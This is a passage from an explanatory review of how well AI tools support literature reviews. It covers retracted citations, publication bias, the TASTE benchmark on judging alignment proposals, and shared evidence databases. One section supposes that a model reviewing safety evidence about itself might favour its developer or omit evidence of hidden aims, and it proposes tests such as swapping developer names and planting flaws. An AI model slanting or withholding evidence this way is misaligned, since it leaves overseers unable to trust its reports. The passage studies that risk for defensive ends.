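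Retracted papers are a different problem because they exist and look sound. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted articles between June and September 2025. It asked each tool for an overview of the topic, the relevant articles, a summary of the retracted one, whether it had been retracted, and why. The best tool, ChatGPT 5, answered all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 articles. Three tools marketed specifically for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did so for none. In overviews of a topic, the tools presented retracted work without a warning in 13 to 53 percent of cases.

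These were free versions from 2025, and current models may do better. A review team can check for retractions without them, using a simple program to look up every included paper in the Retraction Watch database, from which the Graz team took its 15 articles.

### Does automation amplify publication bias?

A tool can handle every reference correctly and still mislead if the published literature is one-sided. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that automated research systems make this worse at each stage. Search tools tend to return papers that support the hypothesis in the query. Language models then turn mixed evidence into a confident story, and AI judges prefer fluent and novel claims. Chauhan begins with a "null result gap":

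Δ = (share of published hypotheses presented as successful) − (share that hold up)

For psychology, Chauhan uses 0.92 and 0.36, which gives a gap of 0.56. The next step is to assign a multiplier to each stage, 1.4 for search, 1.3 for writing and 1.2 for judging, and to multiply them:

1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18

The 2.18 multiplier is an estimate from rounded values that Chauhan chose, loosely based on related research. Chauhan never ran a pipeline to measure the bias in its output. Multiplying psychology's 0.56 by 2.18 gives 1.22, but a difference between two shares cannot exceed 1. Chauhan therefore calls the result an index and says that its direction matters more than its size.

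But the formula also assumes this direction, since Chauhan defines every multiplier as at least 1. A pipeline that corrected for publication bias or removed retracted papers might have a multiplier below 1 at that stage, which the formula doesn't allow. The studies that Chauhan cites for single stages are better evidence. In one, language models' summaries broadened a paper's claims in 26 to 73 percent of cases, and did so nearly five times as often as human summaries. To measure the whole effect, researchers could give a pipeline a set of studies that includes the unpublished null results, then only the published ones, and compare its conclusions with those of a human team.

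The direction of publication bias in alignment research is already unclear. A search that favours positive results could bias a review in either direction, towards alarm if the query is about deception or towards reassurance if it is about safeguards.

### Judging alignment research

Appraising alignment studies takes more than finding and copying their contents, and the closest test of models' ability to do it uses research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measured how often models agree with experienced safety researchers about which of two proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

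Before the discussion, researchers agreed with one another 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards, they agreed on 68 percent of the judgements they felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs and an estimated human agreement of 77 percent. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so 60 percent is barely distinguishable from chance.

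Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, agreeing with the researchers 69 percent of the time. If those 74 are part of the 92, it agreed with them on only about four of the other 18. That is worse than guessing and suggests that it consistently favoured something the researchers did not value. This may have been how closely each proposal answered its question. Baig and colleagues have some evidence that models give this too much weight when both proposals answer the same question.

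Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better, scoring near chance even though both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. General ability therefore does not seem to be enough for this kind of judgement.

A reader of the forum post about *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both people and Fable 5. The reader estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web. Both might score higher with better elicitation. The benchmark also treats the researchers' preferences as correct, although nobody knows which proposals would have led to good research. Because proposals have no results, a model's score is only indirect evidence of how well it would appraise a finished experiment.

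### Models that review evidence about themselves

Developers already use their own models to examine evidence about those models' safety. For example, Anthropic used an AI agent in its first search for break-ins, and the search missed a fourth incident. An ordinary gap in the search could explain the omission without any bias in the agent's favour.

A model used to review AI research may miss a flaw that it shares with the model being studied, especially if both come from the same developer. Training could also have taught it to describe its developer's products favourably. A model with hidden aims would have a reason to leave out evidence of them, though Anthropic has found no such long-term deception in its models. *SciLitBench* comes closest to testing any of this, because its papers are about AI tools for reviewing. The models tested missed at least three-quarters of the limitations in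 those papers, but without a comparison on another subject, this looks like a general weakness rather than favouritism.

Researchers could test a model for favouritism by giving it two copies of a set of safety reports, with the developers' names swapped in one, and checking whether its verdicts change. A second model, from another company, could extract the same data, and people could check only the results on which the two disagree. This would miss errors that both models make, so the team would also need to plant flaws in the reports and count how many each model finds.

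### Shared evidence databases

In *Will AI speed up literature reviews or derail them entirely?*, Reynolds fears that AI-generated fake papers threaten evidence synthesis as a whole. Faster reviewing would not help, because a review does not change when one of its papers turns out to be false. Reynolds and co-authors propose that different institutions host a network of continually updated databases, which AI could help to build. Each database would hold the findings on a broad subject. Reviewers could then quickly answer many narrow questions from the same checked findings, and when a journal retracted a paper, the host would remove or correct its entry once for everyone.

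The tests of AI tools support this division of work. Al Kalbani and colleagues had each tool fill in a database with a quotation and page number for every article, so a program could check all the quotations at once. In the written syntheses, a person had to find and check each quotation by hand. Current models are best at copying text, and a database lets people see what a model has copied before anyone draws a conclusion from it.

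A shared database also spreads its mistakes further. If an extractor records a cheating rate of 6 percent as 60, every review that uses the entry will repeat the error, and their agreement will look like confirmation. If separate teams had extracted the data, their figures would probably have differed, and someone would have checked the paper again. Having several hosts helps only if they extract the data independently, which takes more work than copying one another's entries. Someone also has to pay for the upkeep, and the people who do it need credit, but universities give almost no credit for updating a survey.
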